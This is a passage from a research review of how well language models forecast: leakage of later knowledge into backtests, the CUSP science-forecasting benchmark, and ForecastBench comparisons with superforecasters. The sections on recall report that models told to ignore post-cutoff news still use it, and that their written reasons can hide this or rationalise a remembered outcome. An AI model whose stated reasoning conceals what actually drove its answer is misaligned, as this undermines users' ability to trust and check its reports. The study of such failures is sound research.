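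The researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions neither model could have read about, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23, so DeepSeek's advantage in late 2024 didn't come from greater general ability. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff rather than at a shared date.

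This answers the objection about difficulty, but DeepSeek's training data also included three more months of ordinary news, which would have helped even if none of it revealed an outcome. Zhang and Stadie show that such recency can matter even when recall is impossible. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, and four did better on the older questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 relative to the crowd's forecasts. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore show a gap without any leakage.

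Recency hardly matters for the claim that the instruction fails, because the models were supposed to ignore all news after 2022. But it means the gap probably overstates how much the models gained from recalling outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie tried to separate the two effects by looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, assuming that background knowledge fades gradually while knowledge of outcomes stops there. They found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 when they compared it with forecasts that related models had made in real time. In a different comparison, they found no significant drop for GPT-5.5 or three other models, but that comparison could reliably detect only drops of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so it could have missed smaller amounts of leakage.

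### Tests for recall in economics and finance

Economists have particular reason to worry about recall because they often test forecasting methods on past decades. In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) propose a check that needs only two prompts. The first gives the date as 15 May 2005 and supplies the US interest rate, growth and inflation. The model must forecast the interest rate a year later without using any other knowledge from after May 2002. The second prompt keeps the same figures and restriction but gives the current date as February 2030. A model that followed the restriction should give the same range of forecasts for both prompts.

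They repeated this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and for three variables, with 100 forecasts per prompt. All three models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed for every variable, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The forecasts differed most around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

A model might react to the year 2030 for some other reason, so Eliseev and Seleznev also compared forecasts across various future dates. These usually differed from each other much less than forecasts for real dates differed from those for fake dates. However, a failed test doesn't prove that the model recalled the outcome. The model may have used events between the date in the restriction and the date of the forecast, which a real forecaster would have known about.

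*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) measures recall more directly. The researchers give Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price went "up" or "down" that day or whether the answer is "unknown". The model's lookahead propensity is the total probability it assigns to "up" and "down", so it is near 1 when the model favours either direction over "unknown" and near 0 when it favours "unknown". For 29 July 2020, when Kodak's shares more than quadrupled at one point after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999 without being given any news. In 7,806 questions about 2024, after the model's training cutoff, the propensity never reached 0.0001.

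Gao and colleagues then had the model judge 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for a company's share price. A judgment one step more favorable was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This association was about 32% stronger when the lookahead propensity was one standard deviation higher. For forecasts of companies' capital spending, based on what managers told investors, the association was about 12% stronger.

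Some of that increase may instead come from headlines being more informative on heavily reported days. The extra effect disappeared in 2024, as expected if it came from recall. But the propensity was practically zero for every company that year, so the test had almost no variation to compare.

*HindsightBench* examines what triggers a model's knowledge of a period. Fifteen models received economic data for up to 258 months and suggested which way the market would go. The test measures how much more often a model's answers are pessimistic in 11 crisis months than in 36 calm ones, both with the date hidden and with it shown. For Qwen3.6-27B, showing the date increased this difference by 19.3 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant for all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but for none of the three from 2024 in which it could be measured.

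In another version, the data carried a date five and a half years off, and the models' pessimism tended to follow the false date. This is strong evidence that the models were responding to the period's reputation as well as to the figures. But newspaper readers in September 2008 would have been gloomy too, so the effect isn't pure hindsight. When the same Qwen model ran at a higher numerical precision, the effect fell to 5.6 points, which could be chance.

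### Do the written reasons reveal recall?

Knowledge of the outcome can apparently improve a forecast without appearing in the model's written reasoning, so reading the reasoning may not reveal recall. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* used GPT-4o to check the reasoning for references to anything after the date in the instruction. GPT-4o found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' texts and 98.2% of the other models' texts, yet the gap in accuracy remained. People who checked a sample of 36 agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time.

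Some leaks were obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, information it was not supposed to use. A forecast by Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to judge. It gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, on the grounds that wars rarely stop within a year. The researchers suspect that this reasoning was a rationalisation of an outcome in the model's training data. But a careful person who didn't know the outcome could have written the same thing, so the wording doesn't show whether the forecast relied on leaked information.

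The fake date tests can distinguish them because they change only the date. For November 2008, the prompt gave growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. DeepSeek-V3.1's answer was that such a low rate meant recession was a greater risk than inflation. Eliseev and Seleznev found this logical and saw little sign that the model had used knowledge of later events. With the same figures and a date in 2030, its answer was that inflation was the greater risk, so the argument in the first answer can't fully explain the 2008 forecast.

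*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) presents a method for auditing a forecast's rationale. The method splits the rationale into separate claims, works out when each piece of information became available, and estimates how much the later information contributed to the forecast. This is useful for leaks that appear in the rationale, such as the NATO ratifications, but it can't detect knowledge that the rationale leaves out.

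Recall could also create a false link between good explanations and accurate forecasts. A model's training data probably contains the most information about the most heavily covered events, so the model can write detailed reasons about them and also get the outcome right. In a within-source comparison based on past events, the better explained forecasts would then be more accurate even if explaining well did not improve the model's forecasts of new events. To test whether a model's reasons are a guide to its accuracy, researchers need questions that resolved after its cutoff.

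### Other ways for the answer to get in

Even when questions are recent, the choice of questions can reveal the answer, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher uses the question in a backtest in 2025. The answer has to be no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. In two collections they examined, at least 3.8% and at least 10% of the questions had resolved early in a way that allowed this kind of deduction.

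Search engines can also leak later information, even when the researcher restricts results by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. The ranking probably reflected later interest in the institute, even if the pages were old. *TEMPO* (2026) reports that giving models date-filtered search results often increased leakage. Training models to respect the date reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

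Developers' stated cutoffs are only approximate. GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and at first gave no date for that year's meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting. *HindsightBench* mostly found the opposite error. For five of the seven models with an official date and a measurable cutoff, recall of market movements stopped three to eight months before the official date. To be safe, a researcher can use only events from after the model's release.

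A clean test can still rank a lucky forecaster above a better one. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election that is a toss-up. A forecaster who answers 50% to each scores 0.25, where lower is better. One who backs a single candidate, answering 90% or 10% to each question, is equally likely to score 0.01 or 0.81. If several models do this with different candidates, one of them will rank first by luck. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with forecasts starting from different dates, so that no single event decides the ranking.

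Average Brier scores can mislead when a test mixes easy and hard questions. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are toss-ups and half concern events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the toss-up score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better score, about 0.10. Models may also have read human forecasts of the same questions, so a model that matches the crowd could be copying it. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that fixing these problems would make the published scores worse.

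### Models trained only up to a certain date

The cleanest backtest uses a model with no later text in its training data, so researchers have trained models from scratch on text from before a fixed date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such projects, including TiMaGPT, a series of small models with yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and Ranke-4B, whose cutoffs run from 1913 to 1946.

Finance has produced the most useful results so far. In *DatedGPT* (2026), Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. In one test, each model classified the following year's headlines as good, bad or neutral for a share price. In a second, the latest model classified all the headlines, including those from years covered by its training data. A signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher in the first test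 and 0.330 points higher in the second. The Sharpe ratio, which compares a portfolio's return with how much that return varies, was 3.20 in the first test and 3.65 in the second. Later knowledge inflated the result, but about 86% of the effect on returns remained without it.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, also found that a date-limited model predicted returns about as well as the best unrestricted ones, and called the bias in this use "modest". But judging whether a headline is good news takes little knowledge of the world. The difference between politics and business in the Metaculus experiment suggests that recall may matter far more for a question like who will win a war.

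Date-limited models are also much weaker than the models people use for advice. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model that averaged 58% on seven tests of common sense and language, against 69% for an unrestricted model of similar size. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents its own models, the earliest of which has training data that stops at 1999, as a conservative lower bound. Researchers can use such models to test whether a forecasting method works without hindsight, but not to measure how well a leading model would forecast without hindsight.

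Tests of the historical models have mainly confirmed that the date limit works. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that TypewriterLM, whose training data stops at 1913, predicts text from after its cutoff about 30% less efficiently than earlier text. The figure for Talkie-1930 is 41%. Unfamiliar words and styles could account for much of the gap, so it is weak evidence about how well the models forecast events.

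Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, propose a substitute that takes less compute and leaves the large model unchanged. They train one small model on the text to forget and another on the text to keep. Before the large model generates each word, they adjust its score for every candidate word by adding a multiple of the "keep" model's score minus the "forget" model's score. Words that the "forget" model scores higher than the "keep" model therefore become less likely. This made a Google model much less likely to name company mergers it had memorised. Merchant and Levy didn't test whether its forecasts then matched those of a model trained without any text about the events.

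### How much accuracy survives

In the most recent comparison, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four current models whether large cancer drug trials would run to completion or stop early, an outcome that is easy to check. One leak was in the public trial registry. For a stopped trial, the registry lists how many patients had joined before the stop, typically about half the planned number, so Fezzi withheld that figure.

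The models also recognised many of the trials. From a description with no title or registration number, they produced the exact eight-digit number for between 43% and 69% of them. The scores below are the chance that a model ranks a completed trial above a stopped one, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Model | Training cutoff | 675 earlier trials | 136 trials settled from December 2025 | 43 of these, settled from July 2026 |
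|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not stated | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |

All four models did worse on the newer trials. These trials differ in kind from the earlier ones and may be harder, which could explain part of the drop. Claude and GPT-5.5 still did clearly better than chance on the 136 trials. The last column includes only nine stopped trials, too few for firm conclusions about any one model.

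Fezzi also checked whether recall explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5. If it did, the lead should have been largest on the 93 trials settled between December 2025 and June 2026, which only Claude could have read about. The lead was 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on the 43 that neither model could have read about. Chance probably inflated the 0.24 figure, but the pattern is the opposite of what recall would produce. The backtest on earlier trials greatly overstated how accurate the four models would be, but it ranked them in the same order as the 136 newer trials did.

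## Forecasting scientific advances: the CUSP benchmark

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called CUSP to test whether models that explain a field's discoveries well can also predict what it will discover next. They found that leading models can often pick out the mechanism behind a future advance, but do no better than chance at predicting whether the advance will happen. The result for mechanisms is fairly clear, but the result for whether advances will happen is much harder to interpret because of how Wu and colleagues built the questions.

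CUSP draws on 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. Most are papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest are widely read AI papers and new records on AI leaderboards. GPT-4o turned the abstracts into questions, and Grok-3 removed questions that misstated the abstract or had no checkable answer. That left 17,429 questions about whether an advance would happen by a given date, which mechanism would produce it, how someone could achieve it, and when it would appear.

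### One discovery, four tasks

One of the events is a study of opioids that Laura Bohn's team at the University of South Florida published in *Nature* in December 2025. Morphine and fentanyl relieve pain by binding to a receptor on nerve cells, which starts a chain reaction. In the first step, a protein attached to the receptor binds a molecule called GTP. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes Bohn as saying that this step is reversible and that some drugs favour the reverse. In mice, small doses of a drug that favours the release of GTP made morphine and fentanyl work better and for longer, without adding to fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart.

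OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose training data ended in August 2025, answered as follows:

| Task | Question, in short | GPT-5.4's answer | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether | By December 2025, will someone show that drugs favouring GTP release strengthen opioid pain relief in mice without more side effects? | No | Yes |
| Whether (altered claim) | By then, will someone show a preference for GTP release without stronger or longer pain relief in mice? | Yes | No |
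| Mechanism | Which of four approaches is most likely to separate pain relief from side effects? | Drugs that activate the receptor only partly | Drugs that favour GTP release |
| When | In which month will the result appear? | November 2029 | December 2025 |
| How | Propose a method and a plan for carrying it out | A long technical plan | None; another model grades it |

GPT-5.4 got every question with a fixed answer wrong, but the reasons it gave were sensible. It answered no to the real claim because the finding was new and narrow, so the base rate for exactly this result by the deadline was low. On the mechanism, it cited disappointing earlier research on two of the other approaches. It proposed fitting a statistical model of the receptor to laboratory measurements and using that model to design new compounds. The excerpt that Wu and colleagues print is detailed and sounds expert, but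 does not mention favouring GTP release.

### How the models scored

GPT-5.4 usually did better on mechanisms than it did here. The table shows results for events after each model's training cutoff, except for the match with the actual method, which covers all events:

| Model | Chose the right mechanism | Right on whether it would happen | Match with the method used (0–10) | Average date error |
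|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 3.30 | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 2.31 | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 2.29 | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 51.9% | 2.25 | 35.9 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.6% | 52.6% | 2.06 | 25.6 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 2.23 | 4.9 months late |

Every model did much better on mechanisms than the 25% expected from guessing. On whether the advance would happen, none beat the 57% that comes from always answering no. Across all events, GPT-5.4's average confidence on mechanisms was 85%, close to its accuracy of 82%. On whether advances would happen, its average confidence was 70%, but it was right only 50% of the time.

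The written plans come closest to a measure of explanatory fluency. A grading model scored each plan for technical detail and for how closely it matched the method scientists actually used. GPT-5.4 scored highest on both, with 6.2 for detail and 3.3 for match. The other models' detail scores ranged from 2.9 to 5.3, while their match scores stayed between 2.1 and 2.3. A model can therefore write a far more detailed plan than another without coming much closer to the method scientists used.

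A low match doesn't mean a plan is bad, since most problems have more than one solution. The grades are also rough. When three researchers graded 60 plans, their scores correlated at only 0.34 with the grading model's.

OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, among others. A brief search found no CUSP scores for models newer than GPT-5.4.

### Missing knowledge or poor forecasting?

A model may forecast badly because it lacks relevant facts or because it draws the wrong conclusions from the facts it has. To separate the two causes, Wu and colleagues had models answer questions about 500 of the events without web search, with search limited to material from before the training cutoff, and with unrestricted search. They call the improvement from limited search the knowledge gap, and the further improvement from unrestricted search the forecasting gap.

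Wu and colleagues scored each predicted date as e^(−0.1*d*), where *d* is the error in months. The right month scores 1, and a date one year off scores 0.30. For events after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 scored 0.24 without search, 0.31 with the limited search and 0.75 with the unrestricted one. The 0.07 gain from limited search is its knowledge gap, and the further 0.44 gain from unrestricted search is its forecasting gap. They conclude that access to earlier knowledge isn't enough for reliable forecasting.

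However, a model with unrestricted search can find the paper and read its date, so the second gap mostly measures the benefit of looking up the answer. Even an ideal forecaster would have such a gap, because nobody can work out from earlier literature exactly when a journal will publish a result. The 0.44 combines GPT-5.4's poor forecasting with this unavoidable uncertainty, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

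Wu and colleagues tried to settle this by giving people the results of GPT-4o's limited searches and asking them about 100 advances in AI. People were right 73.0% of the time on whether the advance would happen, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67.0% of the time on mechanisms, against 40.0%. This suggests that better forecasts were possible from the same information. But many of the events had already happened when people answered, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, they may have absorbed some of the outcomes without realising it. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models in the study, so the comparison doesn't show that people would beat GPT-5.4.

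### The same failure on past events

The models did not do much better on events from before their cutoffs, which suggests that they had no particular difficulty with the future. GPT-5.4 was right about whether the advance happened 50.3% of the time for events before its cutoff and 49.1% for events after it. Its accuracy on mechanisms fell from 83.0% to 79.2%, and the overall grade for its plans did not change. Its date score was slightly better after the cutoff (0.27 against 0.23), and DeepSeek R1's more than doubled. In the Metaculus tests, by contrast, models did much worse on events after their cutoffs.

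One explanation is that the models had read about many of the earlier papers but had not retained such narrow claims, which would make CUSP a fairly clean test with little leakage. Another is that something in the questions keeps scores near chance whatever a model knows. In either case, equally poor scores on earlier and later papers are not evidence of a weakness specific to forecasting.

### Can anyone answer the yes-or-no questions?

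Every original claim in CUSP came true, because Wu and colleagues started from published results. A fair test of a forecaster's probabilities would also need claims that looked just as promising beforehand but failed. Wu and colleagues instead had GPT-4o create false claims by raising a number in a real one or adding a condition. For example, one paper reported that a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick reduced electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels, and GPT-4o changed the figure to 75.

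Always answering no scores 57% because 3,656 of the claims are altered and 2,755 are original, a ratio the model has no access to. If both kinds count equally, always answering no scores 50%, and GPT-5.4 scores 51.6% across all events. That is still poor, because it answered yes to 63.5% of the original claims and 60.3% of the altered ones.

But a yes or no answer doesn't show how likely a forecaster thinks a claim is. Suppose a model gives the 70-decibel claim a 30% chance and the 75-decibel claim a 20% chance. It has put the two in the right order, and its odds may be about right, since most claims this specific don't come true by a set date. GPT-5.4 gave a similar reason for saying no to the opioid claim. Yet the model in the example has to answer no to both claims, so it scores 50%, the same as a model that can't tell them apart. To find out whether models can tell real advances from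 altered ones, researchers could ask them which claim in each pair is more likely.

Some of the altered claims may not have a knowable answer. The answer key treats a claim as false if the abstract doesn't support it, but a claim can be true without appearing in the abstract. In an example about metal catalysts, GPT-4o added the condition that the particles be smaller than 2 nanometres. The abstract gives no particle sizes, so the finding may or may not hold for particles that small. The altered opioid claim is also ambiguous, because a study that measured GTP release but never tested pain relief might count as a yes. Human reviewers agreed with Grok-3 about most of the questions it kept, but they relied on the same abstracts.

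Unrestricted search provides a rough check on whether the questions are answerable, because a model that can look up the answers should do well if public sources settle them. With search, GPT-5.4 improved from 84.1% to 95.6% on mechanisms but only from 49.9% to 59.9% on whether the advance happened. For events after its cutoff, search made it more accurate on real claims but less accurate on altered ones, probably because it found the real paper and overlooked the changed detail. Unanswerable questions can't fully explain GPT-5.4's low score, since GPT-4o, which is more inclined to say no, reached 77.9% with the same kind of search.

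### Why the dates look late

Only advances that happened have a date, and this alone makes forecasts look late. Suppose 100 possible advances are each equally likely to arrive in any of the next 60 months. A forecaster who knows these odds should guess about month 30 for every one. Around 12 will arrive in the first seven months, and if the benchmark closes then, only those 12 count. The guesses for those 12 will be about 26 months late on average, although the forecaster made no mistake. The benchmark covers only the seven months after GPT-5.4's cutoff, so the model was in a similar situation.

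The same limit makes it misleading to compare GPT-5.4's date score with that of a constant guess. Wu and colleagues point out that always naming the average publication date of the events after the model's cutoff would score 0.857, far above GPT-5.4's 0.27, but only someone who knew that all the events fell within those seven months could have used that rule. Llama 3.3 has the best date score (0.50) largely because many of its guesses fell around the middle of 2025, inside the period the benchmark covers.

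Publication dates also depend on how long peer review takes. *Characterization of the GTPγS release function of a G protein-coupled receptor*, by Bohn and Stahl, reports laboratory work that accompanied the opioid study. They submitted it on 2 April 2025, and it came out in December, on the same day as the study in *Nature*. A forecaster would have had to guess the length of the review as well as the date of the discovery.

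Even so, only 54% of GPT-5.4's dates were within two years of the right one. The average of 9.5 months understates how far off they were, because early and late guesses cancel out. In April 2026, when the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, Wu and colleagues also asked models when an AI system would reach 83%. A system did so in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This was a real forecast, but the first such questions to resolve will always be the ones where progress came quickly.

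### Predicting the result of an experiment

The answers to CUSP's yes-or-no questions depend both on what would happen if someone tried an idea and on whether anyone will try it, succeed and publish by the deadline. Other researchers have tested only the first by describing a study and having models predict the result. Models have done considerably better at this.

The best-known early test is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Test-takers choose between an original neuroscience abstract and a version with a substantially different result. Models did better than neuroscientists, and the models were more often right when they were confident. Because the two versions appear side by side, a tendency to say yes or no can't affect the score as it can in CUSP.

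The models didn't have to explain their choices. As *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes, researchers measured how surprising each version was to the model, word by word, and took the less surprising one as its choice. Models trained on reversed text also did very well, although nobody could have read an explanation from them, so accuracy on this task clearly doesn't depend on explanatory fluency. Models may partly be detecting signs of editing, especially in test cases that GPT-4 wrote. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* used 100 of those cases, and the models' lead over experts was smaller on them than on cases written by neuroscientists. If GPT-4's editing had given the models the answers, we would expect the lead to be larger.

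Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, had a system predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. The system combined a version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task with a tool for finding related papers. It was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing, well ahead of human experts, and 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, which it could not have read about. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on the outcomes of such comparisons matched or beat leading general models. Practice with real outcomes, the condition that Kahneman and Klein set for trusting intuition, may therefore matter more than general ability.

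Results in the natural sciences are weaker. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) drew 405 prediction tasks from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Fifteen models were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and experts in the relevant subfields about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose with how predictable they rated a result, from about 5% for results they thought nobody could predict without running the experiment to about 80% for those they thought most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

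Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background facts selected by experts, which raised accuracy by about three percentage points. When the models wrote their own background first, most became less accurate than they had been with none. The background they wrote often contained irrelevant details or misleading assumptions, so longer answers that looked more knowledgeable went with worse predictions.

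The social sciences offer both the most encouraging results and a warning about plausibility. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of Americans in 70 survey experiments, then calculated each experiment's effect from those answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects, as good as human forecasters or better.

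But simulated answers can resemble real people's and still give inaccurate estimates of treatment effects. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found larger errors in the estimated effects when changes to the prompts brought simulated answers closer to real ones. A researcher who chose the most realistic simulation could therefore get a worse prediction.

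### Forecasts from research plans

The strongest recent evidence comes from newer models and avoids part of CUSP's selection problem. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) took its questions from plans that economists registered before finishing their studies. The plans list what the researchers will measure, regardless of whether the treatment works, so disappointing results count too, as long as the researchers report them. Models forecast the size of each effect without web search, and the study compared their forecasts with papers released after the models' cutoffs.

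For GPT-6 Astra, this gave 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about half a point on a school test with a standard deviation of 10 points. Because many real effects are small, comparing Astra with simple rules is more informative. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The much older GPT-5.1 scored 0.030 on the same questions.

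The models also gave ranges that were supposed to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. The width of these models' ranges was therefore a useful sign of how hard a result was to predict, which Sehwag and colleagues' models did not provide. The difference could come from newer models, the subject, or asking for a range instead of a rating from 1 to 5.

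Vivalt didn't compare the models with human experts, and 21 papers is a small sample. The plans were also unusually detailed, and models tended to do better on longer ones, so we can't assume the same accuracy for a vague business proposal. The models returned explanations with their forecasts, which Vivalt used to check that the models had understood the units. Researchers could also use these explanations for a within-source comparison.

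## Language models against superforecasters: ForecastBench and Metaculus

Vivalt's study of economics experiments left open whether expert forecasters would have beaten the models. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments, both long-running projects, make that comparison for world events. Both use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't recall the answers.

### How ForecastBench works

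*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a test that stays current because its organisers publish new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Developers have 24 hours to submit their models' probabilities. The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and regularly updated statistics. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its recent average. Another asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. For these, entrants in the main contest also see the market's probability from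 ten days before the forecasts are due. The organisers score the two halves separately and average the results.

When forecasters answer different questions, their raw Brier scores need correcting for difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the correction, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the raw score. For a market question, this estimate is the market's Brier score. If the market gives 60% to an event that happens, the difficulty is 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% has a raw score of 0.09 and an adjusted score of −0.07, which means they beat the market.

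Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty by fitting a statistical model to all forecasters' results, with one number for each forecaster's skill and one for each question's difficulty. Suppose superforecasters beat an older language model by 0.04 on questions from 2024, and a new language model beats the same older one by 0.05 on questions from 2026. This method would put the new model 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same question.

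The weak point is the older model used to connect 2024 with 2026. Its knowledge goes out of date, so it may forecast worse in 2026 than it did in 2024, which would make the new model look better than it is. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous writer, the organisers therefore stop using a model to estimate question difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. However, connecting 2024 with the present then requires more models, and each link adds some error.

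### From a clear human lead to likely parity

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public forecast on 200 questions, and Karger and colleagues compared them with 17 models. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, and the public's scored 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 even though it saw the market prices. The best score by a model without those prices was 0.136. Models did especially badly on questions about pairs of events, such as the chance that both would happen. With those questions included, GPT-4o scored 0.130 and the superforecasters 0.076, although Karger and colleagues calculated the human forecasts for the pairs by treating the two events as independent.

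By October 2025, the public's median forecast had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. Superforecasters still led with an adjusted score of 0.081, and GPT-4.5 came next with 0.101. Bastani and colleagues projected from the rate of improvement that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with an uncertainty range from December 2025 to January 2028.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented a system whose results were "statistically indistinguishable" from those of superforecasters. The comparison was a backtest on two earlier rounds of ForecastBench, in which the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters scored 0.111. Metaculus was unconvinced in its review of the field, *AI forecasting in 2026*, because backtests can leak outcomes and the system's live test covered only 64 questions.

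In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, introduced a new scale called the Brier Index. Epoch AI describes it as running from 0% to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess. The formula is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the adjusted Brier score with the average difficulty added back, so a B of 0.04 becomes 80%. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system 75.8. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the result.)

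By July, the superforecasters had lost their lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them.

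Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. This result gives no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove equality, because a small real gap would look the same. The other entries had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, so their results fit equality less well. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

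It also announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public as of early December.

### What the leading systems do

In January 2026, Cassi and xAI were tied for second place behind the superforecasters, though they had used very different methods. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports how the two teams described those methods.

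Cassi's system broke each question into sub-questions, wrote search queries, collected recent articles and discarded the irrelevant ones. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 then made forecasts, and another model read their reasoning and produced a final probability. If that probability was far from the market price, a model reviewed it again and could change it. This last step alone improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, a large gain compared with the 0.017 gap still remaining between the leading systems and the superforecasters.

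xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, web search and a programming tool, had it forecast eight times, and averaged the answers. A newer model with a simple method thus matched older models with an elaborate one.

Averaging forecasts cancels some of their errors, as it did with the judgments of Goldberg's 29 psychologists. Many developers combine models from different companies, which are less likely to share mistakes. The system in *AIA Forecaster* also has a supervising model look into disagreements between several forecasts and search for more information if necessary.

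Some developers apply a statistical correction called Platt scaling because models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. It converts a probability to log odds, multiplies by one number and adds another, both fitted to past forecasts. If the multiplier is 1.5 and nothing is added, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, and one of 30% becomes 22%. When Metaculus applied the correction to forecasts from early 2025, the Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. Platt scaling uses only the forecast probability and past outcomes, so it can make forecasts more accurate without changing the reasons behind them. Cassi found that current models are already well calibrated, so it doesn't use the correction.

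Surveys of developers give some idea of which other steps matter. Among 39 who took part in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, those who used more sources of research tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). About a third of the prize winners looked up how similar past questions had turned out, and none of the others did. Among the winners, calculating base rates and limiting how extreme a forecast could be were each associated with higher scores. But only ten of the 39 hadn't won a prize, and developers who took one of these steps may have been more careful in general.

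Telling a model to reason in an impressive way doesn't seem to help. In two of Metaculus's prompt experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse than others. Two small trials that combined forecasts from several imaginary personalities found little or no benefit.

### How much of the gain comes from the model?

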